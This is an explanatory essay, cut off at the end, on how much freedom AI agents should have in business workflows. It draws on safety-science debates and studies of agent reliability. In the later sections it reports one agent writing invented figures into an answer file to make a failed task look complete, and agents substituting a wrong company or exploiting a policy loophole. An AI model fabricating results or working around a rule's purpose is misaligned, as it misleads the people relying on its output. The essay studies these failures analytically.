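# How much freedom to adapt should an AI agent have in a workflow?

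## What can a designer fix in advance, and what can be left to the agent?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, so it can draft an email but can't send one on its own. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. The model picks an action, other software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then picks the next action. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process office paperwork. An agent's designer has to decide how much of the work to specify in advance and how much to leave to the model. An agent's adaptive latitude is the range of choices it may make for itself about what to do, how, in what order and with which tools.

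There is no agreed definition of an agent, as the Singapore regulator IMDA acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework, written for organisations that deploy agents, instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Researchers who train agents need a more precise definition. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by its policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), which is the probability that the agent takes action a at step t, given the history h of its observations, actions and any rewards so far. The next action depends on what has happened during the run, so nobody can tell from the design alone every step the agent will take. The agent may also handle two identical documents differently, because the policy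 gives probabilities.

An imaginary company hands its supplier invoices to an agent. The work has six steps: read the invoice, match it to a purchase order, resolve any mismatch with the supplier, update the supplier's details, pay, and record the payment in the accounts.

### Fixed workflows, self-directing agents and the forms between

The usual way to classify such systems comes from *Building effective agents*, a developer guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It separates systems in which predefined code paths direct the model from those in which the model directs its own process.

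In a fixed workflow, people or code set the steps and branches in advance, and the model only fills in bounded steps. At the imaginary company, a program would call the model to extract the supplier's name and the amounts from the invoice. The program itself would then compare them with the order, and would call the model again only if it needed a letter about a discrepancy. In a self-directing agent, the model chooses its own next step and tools in a loop until it judges the task done. The company would give it the invoice, the tools and an instruction to settle what the company owes. Anthropic notes that such agents are often simple to build, and that developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

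A fixed workflow can still vary a good deal from run to run. Some supercomputing software builds its list of tasks as it goes, or picks the next simulation based on the results of the last one. But programmers wrote the rules for those choices beforehand, as *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) points out. With an agent, the tasks depend instead on how the model interprets intermediate results.

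A designer can sometimes take the steps from the subject matter. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) describes a system that assigns customs codes to goods. The tariff is organised by chapter, heading and subheading, and the system works through those levels in order. The model can check and repair its work within a stage, but it does not plan the stages. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026), on software for modelling debris flows, treats the choice as one about where control flow (the order in which a program's steps run) should be decided. The software's developers objected that a self-directing agent would have to work out the right sequence again on every run, including steps that should always happen, so they fixed the sequence and used agents only where judgement was needed.

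IMDA describes most business deployments as hybrids of deterministic rules and some autonomy. One common hybrid is routing, where the model decides what kind of invoice has arrived and code sends it down the branch for that kind. In another, which Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central model splits the job into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand and passes them to other model calls. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a bounded loop for open-ended tasks, in which the program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, and the model makes each decision. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes an agent that occupies one node of a workflow from an agent that plans the path through it.

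*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer scale, which grades systems on two counts. The first is when the structure of the work is settled: before deployment, before a particular run, or during the run. The second is how far that structure can change once the system is in use: it may not change at all, or the system may select among existing parts, generate a new plan for the case in hand, or edit the plan partway through. Yue and colleagues would class an invoice system as static if a programmer wrote the branch that skips the mismatch step when there is no mismatch, even though such a system sounds adaptive. A system that writes a new plan for each invoice before starting is dynamic, even if it then follows the plan exactly. One that adds a phone call to the supplier after an email bounces is editing its plan during the run.

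### The limits a designer can set

A designer can fix more than the order of steps. A path constraint limits which steps the agent takes and in what order, as in "Check the order, then the delivery note, then the price." A boundary constraint limits what the agent may access or cause, but lets it choose the steps. For example, an agent told "Never pay more than the order allows" can decide how to comply.

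Boundary constraints come in two main sorts. Permissions govern the tools, data and money within the agent's reach, while limits on the result govern what the finished work must and must not look like. Designers also choose the moments at which a person has to approve. For the invoice agent the settings might look like this:

| What the designer limits | A tight setting | A loose setting |
|---|---|---|
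| Path | Code runs the six steps in a set order | The agent picks its own steps |
| Permissions | The agent can read invoices and orders, nothing else | The agent can send email, edit supplier records and make payments |
| Result | Pay only when every line equals the order | Settle what the company fairly owes |
| Approval | A clerk confirms every action | A clerk audits some payments afterwards |

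A designer can set what an agent is able to do separately from how freely it chooses its steps. IMDA gives the example of a software engineering agent. In one version, the agent can search and read any files it chooses to diagnose a fault, but it can't change anything. In another, it can browse the web and modify files, but only by following a set procedure or with a person's approval at each step.

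IMDA plots such cases on two axes, action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For the invoice agent, it helps to separate freedom to plan from human involvement, because an agent may follow a rigid procedure with nobody watching, or choose its own steps but have to wait for a clerk before it pays. Limits on the result should also be considered separately, since an agent with wide permissions and freedom to plan can still be bound by a hard rule that payments to a supplier never exceed the value of the goods received.

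Approval can also be stricter or looser. In the strictest of IMDA's four arrangements, a person reviews and approves every action. In the second, a person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time. In the third, the agent stops only at failures or critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. In the loosest, people observe and may audit the work afterwards. A person who approves every step in effect controls the agent's path, while approving only large payments enforces a boundary and leaves the path to the agent.

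A designer can also give one agent different amounts of freedom for different tasks. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a fix and carries it out once the user confirms, with no engineer involved. For about 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The remaining 10%, which include security changes, are off limits to the agent.

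It also matters whether the designer puts a limit in the agent's prompt or in code. The model may depart from a procedure in its written instructions, even one that looks just like a fixed workflow. An agent that organises its work purely through free-form prompting may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition, according to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026). Code that controls the sequence can block an irreversible action until a person approves it. IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval through the surrounding system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

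### Some vocabulary from safety science

People who study accidents in aviation, industry and hospitals have argued for decades about how closely to control work, and their terms also apply to agents. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care by Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), contains most of the terms relevant here.

Safety-I is Erik Hollnagel's label for the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong. People who take this view try to remove causes of failure and limit variation. Safety-II is the view that safety means as many things as possible going right, which depends on people adjusting their work to conditions. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, Safety-I investigators start from the one failure, while Safety-II investigators also examine the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel and colleagues present the two views as complementary.

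Work-as-imagined is the work as procedures describe it, and work-as-done is the work as it actually happens. For example, an accounts manual may tell a clerk to raise every query through the supplier's web portal, but she rings someone she knows there because the portal takes three days. Yue and colleagues make a roughly similar distinction for agent systems between the template, which is the reusable design, and the execution trace, which records what happened in one run, including failed tool calls and retries. The comparison is imperfect because software does execute the template, while nobody may ever have followed the manual.

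Performance variability means differences in how a task gets done from one occasion to the next, whether useful, harmless or harmful. Hollnagel and colleagues trace much of the variability in human work to the adjustments people make when instructions are incomplete or when time and resources run short. These adjustments are approximate but usually good enough.

Two functions are coupled when one depends on the other's output, and the coupling is tight when there is little slack, time or room for substitution between them. In the invoice process, payment is tightly coupled to the supplier's details because the money goes to whatever account is on file, and the company may not get it back. Payment and record-keeping are more loosely coupled because the entry in the accounts can usually wait until the next morning.

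Work is tractable when it is stable enough and well enough understood to be described fully in advance. Hollnagel and colleagues consider manufacturing relatively tractable and health care often intractable. A single process can have both tractable and intractable parts, as invoice processing does.

### Two invoices

A packaging supplier bills the imaginary company £840 for 400 boxes at £2.10 each. The purchase order shows the same quantity and price, and the warehouse has logged 400 boxes. The agent reads the invoice, finds the order, and has nothing to query or change. It pays into the account on file on the due date and records the payment. A fixed workflow and a self-directing agent could well take the same steps here in the same order.

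A month later the supplier's premises flood. A sister firm, which the company has never dealt with, ships 700 of the 1,000 boxes outstanding on two orders. The boxes are slightly larger than those ordered and are priced at £2.30 each. The firm deducts £90 for an earlier overcharge and emails a single invoice for £1,520 under its own name, with its own bank account. It wants payment by Friday and won't release the other 300 boxes until it is paid. The company's packing line will run out of boxes on Monday.

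The company's procedure covers each oddity on its own. It requires a query to the supplier's registered contact about a price difference, a phone call to the same contact about a new bank account, and a registration form and a ten-day wait for an unknown supplier. But the contact's phone is dead because of the flood, and ten days is too long. The procedure also requires a clerk to approve any payment above £5,000, but this payment is only £1,520, so it doesn't need approval under that rule.

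A fixed workflow would probably stop at the first field that failed to match and put the invoice in a queue for a person. It might instead take the branch for unknown suppliers and start the ten-day wait while the boxes ran out. A self-directing agent with the right tools could look up the sister firm in a public register, ask the warehouse what had arrived, look for another contact number at the old supplier, or offer to pay for the delivered boxes first. It could also trust the email and change the bank details, even though a thief who had heard about the flood would have sent much the same message.

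The designer has to set the limits before either invoice arrives, and the six steps need different limits. The company gains little from letting the agent vary how it records a payment. But the agent may need to improvise when it queries a supplier whose office is flooded, or when a supplier changes its bank account, where a mistake sends the money to a stranger. For each step, the designer can weigh what the company loses by fixing it against what it risks by leaving it open.

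## Why do some safety thinkers limit variation while others rely on it?

Safety thinkers who want to limit variation and those who rely on it both have persuasive examples, but the examples tend to come from different kinds of work.

### The case for limiting variation

*Variability* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2019) opens a largely sympathetic account of Safety-I with the history of screw threads. Blacksmiths once forged each nut to fit one particular bolt, which worked as long as the same blacksmith did the repairs. In the nineteenth century, Joseph Whitworth proposed standard threads so that parts from different makers would fit together. Builders similarly used their experience of which timbers could hold up a house to write codes, which later became regulations. These rules let new builders learn from earlier collapses without repeating them.

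Sometimes a designer can remove a known hazard altogether. An aircraft may contain miles of wiring, so engineers gave it male and female connectors to prevent mechanics from joining the wrong ends. *Safety-III*, by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, describes the same idea in hospitals, where separate tubes carry drugs, oxygen and liquid food. If each kind of tube has its own connector, even an exhausted nurse can't attach the food to the wrong line. A written policy would reduce mix-ups but probably wouldn't end them. The safer design is more expensive and slower to use than universal connectors.

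Fixed responses also help when there is no time to think. Few people would want a driver to deliberate about whether to brake each time a child runs into the road. Pilots can't be experts on every part of an aircraft, and in an emergency they may have twenty seconds before a crash. Leveson points out that nobody can reason from first principles in that time, so airlines teach pilots set responses to particular conditions. Training also covers trying something else when the procedure doesn't work.

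People who learn by adjusting also need to survive their mistakes. Ale and colleagues describe the alternative to prevention as a cycle of trial, error and correction, in which the first error may be fatal. Their example is the Minuteman missile, which nobody can repair in flight. Its engineers looked for dangerous combinations of failures before launch, using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how separate failures could combine.

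Departures from a rule can spread even when they do no harm at first. Ale and colleagues suggest that if a company puts off repainting a white storage tank because a little rust seems harmless, everybody will be used to a brown tank some years later. Leveson similarly argues that when people skip a step and nothing bad happens, they conclude that the step was unnecessary. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw and a gradual change in how operators worked combined to give a patient a massive overdose. A long run of successes is weak evidence of safety if the dangerous conditions are rare.

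Even a high success rate may not be high enough. The United States had about 125 million workers in 2019, of whom 5,333 died from injuries at work. Cooper (2020) calculates in *The Emperor has no clothes* that if only 99.9% of them had survived, 125,000 would have died. Someone trying to reduce such deaths has good reason to study them.

### The argument for relying on variation

"Safety-I" is a name that critics gave to this way of thinking. Hollnagel and colleagues date it to industrial safety between about 1965 and 1985, when plants had little information technology and their parts depended less on one another. A manager then could more or less assume that the procedures were complete and that the designers had foreseen every contingency. Health care adopted the same assumptions in the 1990s, the white paper's authors complain, although hospitals bore little resemblance to a 1970s factory.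 Their argument against those assumptions runs roughly as follows:

1. Conditions at work never fully match the procedure.
2. People therefore have to adjust what they do.
3. They are short of time and information, so their adjustments are approximate.
4. Successes and failures both come from these approximate adjustments.
5. Therefore "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work."

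The first two steps fit a hospital emergency department well. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes work instructions that assume the department has enough capacity for its patients. In practice, the number of ambulances and the number of free beds elsewhere in the hospital both vary. Staff order tests early, switch between patients while waiting for results, decide who can wait longer, and borrow space from an assessment unit. No set of instructions could specify all this in advance.

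Even people who favour limits accept that rules alone don't keep work going. Ale and colleagues mention that workers can protest by following every regulation to the letter, which would hardly work if ordinary output didn't depend on bending some of them. This dependence puts workers in what Sidney Dekker calls a double bind, since a manager may blame them afterwards either for following the rule or for departing from it.

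More detailed planning has limits too. Lisanne Bainbridge remarked in 1983 that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator through automation still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer couldn't think how to automate. Hollnagel and colleagues, who cite her, believe the same is true of written procedures. As work gets more complicated, its details become less certain, and the system may change before anyone finishes describing it.

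The third step is about what Hollnagel calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. The more time people spend preparing for a task, the less time they have to do it. A doctor who waited for every test result before choosing which patient to see first would choose more accurately but see fewer patients, so doctors make a reasonable guess instead.

The fourth and most distinctive step is the claim by Hollnagel and colleagues that, in people and organisations, the same habits can lead to success or to an accident. Safety-I, as they describe it, assumes that a component either works or has failed, so an accident must have a different kind of cause from a success. They think this is true of machines. The 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which two airliners collided on a runway, illustrates their claim about people and organisations. Ale and colleagues list some of the conditions: flights diverted to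 a small airfield, pilots and co-pilots with very different amounts of experience, controllers with limited English, and take-offs in poor visibility. Airlines treated each of these as routine, and on other days each had helped to keep the traffic moving.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An older idea from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, supports the first two steps. In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby used the term "regulator" for any person or device whose job is to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces.

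Suppose the accounts manual at the packaging company's customer allows a clerk only to query a problem invoice with the supplier or reject it. Four kinds of problem turn up, each with a different remedy. A wrong price needs a query, a duplicate bill needs a rejection, a missing delivery note needs a call to the warehouse, and a changed bank account needs to be confirmed by calling a number the company already trusts. The clerk can therefore settle at most two of the four.

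The simplest form of the law applies when no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. With D disturbances and R responses, there are then at least D/R different outcomes. The clerk faces four disturbances with two responses, so there are at least 4/2 = 2 outcomes. The company wants only one outcome, paying the right party what it owes, but it can't get that every time unless it gives the clerk more responses.

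But the law concerns only the number of available responses, and doesn't guarantee that the clerk will choose well among them. A clerk who may do anything can also pay a thief. The company could also reduce the number of disturbances, for example by making suppliers use a form that requires a delivery note with each invoice. Whitworth's standard threads helped in much the same way, because mechanics no longer had to deal with odd-sized bolts.

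The law's assumption that different disturbances need different responses may not hold. One response, most commonly stopping, sometimes gives an acceptable result for many disturbances. As Hollnagel and colleagues note, airlines can cancel flights in bad weather, and much of the aviation system shut down after the attacks of September 2001 and again when an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010. An emergency department, however, often can't put off treating a patient until conditions improve. A short list of permitted responses can therefore handle many disturbances when waiting does little harm, but not when the delay itself is harmful.

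### Does the conclusion follow?

The first four steps can all be true while the fifth is false. All nourishment and all food poisoning come from eating, yet kitchen hygiene prevents much of the poisoning with little loss of nourishment. Limits on work can be just as selective. The special tube connectors stop a nurse from joining the wrong tubes, but the nurse can still decide whom to treat first, when to call a doctor and whether to question the prescription. The connectors are a boundary constraint that removes a harmful variation and leaves nearly all the useful ones.

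Hollnagel and colleagues choose very different examples of constraint. One is a rule that doctors must read and apply all fifty or more pages of a guideline every time a patient comes in with a headache. Another is the more than 2,000 policies technically in force in some public health systems. Staff who followed all of these would have hardly any time to treat anyone. The examples are good evidence against overloading people with instructions, but not against the tube connector.

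The white paper also recommends the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which relies on telling good variation from bad. FRAM maps the functions in a system and how variation in one spreads to others. Analysts then look for ways to dampen variation that may lead to unwanted outcomes and amplify variation that may lead to wanted ones. This assumes that some limits on variation do more good than harm. Verhagen and colleagues add that FRAM's users get little guidance on how to dampen variation, other than by returning to constraints on people's behaviour.

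A better reply in defense of Safety-II is that designers often can't tell the two kinds of variation apart beforehand. Hollnagel and colleagues hold that distinct failures cause adverse outcomes less often than combinations of familiar variations that everyone had thought irrelevant to safety. A ban on diverting airliners to small airfields would have prevented the Tenerife collision, but it would also have blocked many diversions that ended safely, including some where the alternative was worse.

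Constraint works well when an action is dangerous in almost any situation, as with the wrong tube. It works badly when the danger comes from a combination of ordinary actions, because a rule against any one of them will mostly stop people from doing something useful. Most jobs contain both kinds of danger, so this argument doesn't settle whether to constrain a whole job.

Hollnagel and colleagues end up close to this position. They accept that tractable, well-engineered systems, including by their account aviation, mining and drug manufacturing, need few adjustments. They also accept that most adverse events are simple enough for the familiar methods, so they would keep those methods and add Safety-II to them. Their view is much milder than the claim that constraints can't make normal work safe.

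Verhagen and colleagues distinguish between kinds of health care. Highly specialised clinics, which treat many patients under much the same conditions, do well with strict work instructions. A large team looking after a patient with several illnesses needs more freedom, and extra barriers may make its work more complicated and less safe. Charles Vincent and René Amalberti similarly sort whole industries into three models, from ultra-adaptive to ultra-safe.

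### Leveson's objections, and some replies

Leveson rejects both labels and calls her own approach Safety-III. It starts from the losses that the people concerned will not accept, such as a patient's death. Engineers then look for hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They try first to eliminate each hazard, then to make it rarer, and finally to limit the harm if it occurs. Leveson agrees with Hollnagel that people usually vary their work for very good reasons. She sees variation as a safety problem only when it goes outside safe boundaries, and she thinks a good design should keep people safe even then.

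Leveson first objects to the idea of things "going right". A chemical plant that meets its daily quota has done something right, but it may also have released toxic waste, and output and pollution can rise together. Counting successes wouldn't reveal this. Hollnagel and colleagues could answer that Safety-II counts only outcomes that are intended and acceptable. But then somebody has to say which outcomes are unacceptable, and that is where Leveson starts. Ale and colleagues likewise argue that if success just means the absence of failure, Safety-II turns back into Safety-I. The objection is serious for the definition of Safety-II, but it doesn't refute the claim that work depends on adjustment.

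Leveson also accuses Hollnagel of "mischaracterizing" standard practice. She thinks purely reactive safety work has never really existed. Hospitals, for example, don't wait for an outbreak before they sterilise their instruments. Engineers have long kept people in automated systems because people can adapt, and she adds that the American aviation regulator is resisting the airlines' wish for single-pilot cockpits on safety grounds. Verhagen and colleagues report an earlier version of her charge, that Safety-I is a straw man, and concede that the "Safety-I" label may lump together different schools of thought.

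The charge is stronger against the white paper's account of engineering than against its account of management. Leveson herself says health care uses few formal methods of prevention. Ale and colleagues, who don't advocate Safety-II, describe operating procedures that read like computer programs and industries that expect a human operator to behave like a robot. So the attitude Hollnagel criticises exists, even if good safety engineers don't share it.

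Leveson is less convincing when she says she can't imagine why accident investigators would study how things usually go right. One of her own cases suggests a reason. A nurse did not give a patient a drug needed before an operation. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. But this operation was new to the hospital, and nobody had told her it required the drug. The usual handover between doctor and nurse didn't cover it, the electronic record didn't show whose job it was, and everyone assumed someone else had given it. This happened three times before investigators applied Leveson's methods. If they had looked only at the omission, the nurse would have seemed careless. They had to learn how the work was ordinarily done to see why the omission made sense, which is very close to what Safety-II recommends.

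In a 2014 book, Hollnagel wrote that constraining variation can't prevent failures because it would also affect the outcomes people want. Leveson replies that a constraint is sometimes worthwhile despite that effect. Pilots lock the cockpit door to keep attackers out, although the lock can also do harm. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Leveson thinks such cases are much less likely than attacks from the cabin, so she would keep the door locked.

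A supporter of Safety-II might answer that Germanwings shows how a barrier can stop the person who could have rescued the situation. Leveson notes that crews have override codes for such cases, but a code that lets a captain in might also help an attacker who forces someone to reveal it. Designers have to estimate how often each danger arises and how bad it would be, as Leveson does in her comparison, rather than call for more or less variation in general.

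Safe boundaries are also hard to locate. Leveson cites Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, who argued that people drift towards the edge of safe behaviour as they look for efficiency. She admits that the only way to find that edge is usually to cross it, and that people may not notice they have crossed it if no accident follows. Safety-II can help here, because studying everyday work can reveal the drift before anyone gets hurt. Leveson would still want a hazard analysis beforehand, since an observer who doesn't know which losses are possible may mistake a dangerous shortcut for a clever adjustment.

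Her most useful criticism for anyone who plans to rely on adaptation is that freedom isn't enough. People can correct a problem only if they can tell something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and have some means of intervening. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the operators lost both their instruments and much of their ability to control the reactors. They were well trained and tried to improvise, but the plant's design left them few ways to do so. Hospitals need backup generators for the same reason, since staff can't make up for a loss of power by adapting alone.

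### How good is the evidence?

Even if the theory is sound, hospitals and companies need to know whether acting on it makes anyone safer. The evidence was thin in the early 2020s. Cooper looked for it in resilience engineering, the research field that produced Safety-II, and cites two reviews. By his reading, the first, which covered 472 publications, reported no studies showing an effect on safety performance. The second covered 46 works and found no quantitative tests of the approach as a way to manage safety. Cooper concludes that nobody knows whether these ideas reduce injuries.

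Cooper isn't neutral. He works at a private firm, BSMS Inc., and favours behaviour-based safety, in which workers observe and score how safely their colleagues behave. He calls his article a position paper, and he treats Safety-II together with two related movements whose advocates sometimes make bolder claims. But Verhagen and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to Safety-II, reached a similar verdict about health care in 2022. Few studies seemed to have developed and tested an intervention. Researchers had analysed many settings with FRAM, but often struggled to show that the work had improved as a result.

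Cooper cites deep-sea fishing as evidence for limiting variation. Skippers who make every decision alone tend to keep fishing as conditions worsen, and fatal incident rates halve when formal safety structures are in place. He presents this as the clearest available comparison of the two philosophies in practice. It is good evidence against having no formal limits, but none of these skippers was following a Safety-II programme, and the white paper doesn't propose leaving safety to one person's judgement.

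Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. Verhagen and colleagues find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events or checking whether staff follow protocols, because its proponents criticise those measures. They suggest using methods from education to assess an organisation's abilities instead, such as how well it learns and responds. But an organisation could improve on those scores and still injure as many people. Cooper notes that the Australian construction industry has used "positive performance indicators" since 1994 to track what companies do about safety, but researchers studying the industry have rarely found reliable links between such indicators and safety outcomes. A convincing trial would probably have to count injuries as well.

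The rival approaches have more evidence behind them, but that evidence doesn't settle the dispute either. Cooper lists decades of studies on particular Safety-I methods, including risk assessment and incident investigation. A study of one method can't show that limiting variation is the right overall policy, and Verhagen and colleagues report that root cause analysis, a standard way of investigating accidents, often oversimplifies what happens in hospitals. Leveson credits systems engineering with the steep fall in aviation accidents. She also says that aviation's safety comes from many measures reinforcing one another, which makes it hard to know how much each contributed. She calls the first uses of Safety-III in health care very promising, but many of those she cites are student theses and workshop presentations.

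Either side could cite some of the best-known successes in patient safety. In the Michigan Keystone project, hospitals reduced infections from catheters placed in large veins. Advocates of standard procedure can point to the checklist and the cart of necessary supplies that the hospitals introduced. But Verhagen and colleagues point out that the teams also had to redesign their daily routines or adapt the checklist to their own wards, and that the project gave nurses more authority. Because all these changes were combined, we can't tell how much of the success came from the checklist and how much from the freedom to alter it.

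## Does the argument for variability hold for AI agents as well as for people?

Safety-II grew out of studies of people at work, and Hollnagel and colleagues did not extend its argument for variability to machines. They say technology can run on its own only while its environment is completely specified and nothing varies unexpectedly. Hospitals don't meet that condition, so people have to adjust to the variation that the technology can't handle.

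This was a fair description of most software in 2015. A program written to read the supplier's name from the third column of a table will fail, or copy the wrong text, if someone moves the column. A language-model agent can often find the name in the new layout.

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, reports an accidental example of an agent adapting to a rule it hadn't been told about. His company's test software let agents use only one tool at a time, but a faulty update had deleted that rule from their instructions. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, repeatedly tried to use several tools at once. After getting an error message, it switched to single calls, either immediately or after repeating the mistake once or twice.

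*Agency is the New Resilience*, by GitHub's research group GitHub Next, argues that we can predict that an agent will reach its goal even if we can't predict its route. Programmers have long written fixed responses to trouble, such as waiting and retrying, but an agent can choose a response to suit the case. If a service rejects a request because the required format has changed, an agent can read the error message and rewrite the request. If a file has moved, the agent can search for it. If an operation fails but still returns the information the agent wanted, the agent can use that information and carry on. The paper offers examples but no measurements, and its conclusion assumes that the agent has understood its situation.

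David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, doubts that assumption. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) returns to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so its actions may suit the model perfectly and still do harm. The invoice agent would do this if it mistook a thief's email for one from the sister firm and promptly paid. Woods comes from the same school of thought as Hollnagel and doesn't object to adaptation as such, but he worries about who or what is doing the adapting.

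Five conditions make a person's adjustments worth trusting, and the clerk who deals with the flooded supplier meets them all. She can check the actual situation, for instance by asking the warehouse what arrived. She knows the purpose of the payment. She notices surprises, such as a bank account in the wrong country. She can usually recover from a mistake, and she has to answer for the result. People fall short on all five when they are tired or rushed, but letting someone improvise is much riskier when any condition is missing altogether. Agents meet some of these conditions much better than others.

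### Variation with and without a reason

Safety-II values variation because people vary their work in response to conditions, but an agent's work may vary even when conditions haven't changed. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and compared pairs of runs in which the same model did the same task with working tools. The two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for one Claude model and 41.7% for three others. Some of the differing results may have been equally acceptable, because the comparison required every recorded field to match. But they can't have been adjustments to circumstances, which were the same apart from one extra line of instructions in some runs. A designer who sees an agent handle two invoices differently therefore can't assume that it was responding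 to a difference between them. Running one invoice several times shows how much variation is random, and any further variation when the invoice changes is more likely to be an adjustment.

The most thorough study of such questions comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They took four measures of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

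- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether its performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. They did each task five times. The researchers also reworded every request in five ways and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

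For a single task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 whether it succeeds every time or fails every time, so the score doesn't measure accuracy. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. An agent that always fails at the same tasks is at least easy to manage, because the designer can give those tasks to somebody else.

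Over the 24 months, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the more open-ended GAIA tasks. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to solve a problem. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

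A supporter of Safety-II could object that taking steps in a different order isn't a defect. Rabanser and colleagues partly agree, and suggest leaving the sequence of steps out of the score for open-ended creative work. Inconsistent outcomes are harder to excuse. The company has no reason to care whether the agent checks the warehouse log before or after the purchase order, but it would care if the agent paid an invoice in one run and rejected an identical one in the next.

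### Seeing the actual state

The clerk can walk over to the warehouse and count the boxes, but an agent has only the information its instructions and tools provide, and it doesn't always use those tools to check. *StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, counted "hallucinated" tool calls, which rest on false assumptions about the agent's surroundings. Of 4,398 runs, 43.9% contained at least one. The share was 46.6% among runs that failed and 32.3% among runs that solved the problem. Failed runs also had the higher share among problems that agents solved on only some attempts, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

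Roig saw much the same behavior in work with databases and spreadsheets. Agents often guessed column names when they could have opened the table and read them. In one case, Maverick had clear instructions to create folders in a particular place. It then looked up the current location, treated that as the right place, and used up its 20 permitted rounds working there.

Extra information can cause agents to make mistakes. When Roig's database contained tables irrelevant to the question, agents tried to use them. DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three models he tested, failed in 10 of 30 runs because it used data it didn't need, for example by multiplying a price by an amount that was already the total.

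Designers cause some of this blindness. An agent's harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and controls what text the model receives. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that in 38 of 237 inspected runs with one combination of model and harness, a routine for shortening the agent's history had replaced tool results with a notice before the model saw them. Skill at adapting can't make up for missing results, just as training couldn't make up for the instruments that the Fukushima operators lost. In another comparison, a Qwen model called nonexistent tools 69 times in one harness and never in the other. Designers can therefore help an agent adapt without changing the model, for example by listing the valid values for each field.

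### Knowing the purpose

An agent may assess a situation correctly and still adapt in pursuit of the wrong goal. Roig's agents had to answer questions about companies in a database, and when a company was missing, the right answer was zero. Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes found that the company was missing and then used one with a similar name. A person who understood what the figure was for would be unlikely to do this. Roig suspects that the models had been trained too strongly to be helpful, though he had no access to the details. In accounts work, the same habit could lead an agent to pay the wrong supplier.

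In a worse case, Maverick had to report the number of customers and their average age from customer records, but couldn't get its program to work. It decided to assume there were 100 customers with an average age of 35.5, and wrote those numbers into the answer file. The file had the right format and all the required fields. Maverick had adapted to difficult conditions, but only by making the job look finished.

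Conversely, an agent can serve the purpose and still get a bad mark. In its 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes a test in which the model played an airline's service agent. A distressed customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy didn't allow, so the expected response was a refusal. The model found that the policy did allow a cabin upgrade, and the customer could change the flights after upgrading. This solution counted as a failure.

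Whether the model deserved to fail depends on why the airline has the rule. If the airline wants customers to pay more for flexible tickets, the upgrade fits the rule's purpose, because the customer pays more. If it wants to keep certain seats from changing hands at all, the model found a loophole. An experienced employee would probably know the reason for the rule, or would ask. Neither the written policy alone nor the test's mark settles the question. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in them, including wrong answers in the answer key.

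The Princeton results are another hint that agents don't reliably understand the purpose of a request. Most of the models coped well when tools failed, but many did noticeably worse when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" express the same wish, and a person who understood it would respond to both the same way.

### Noticing surprise

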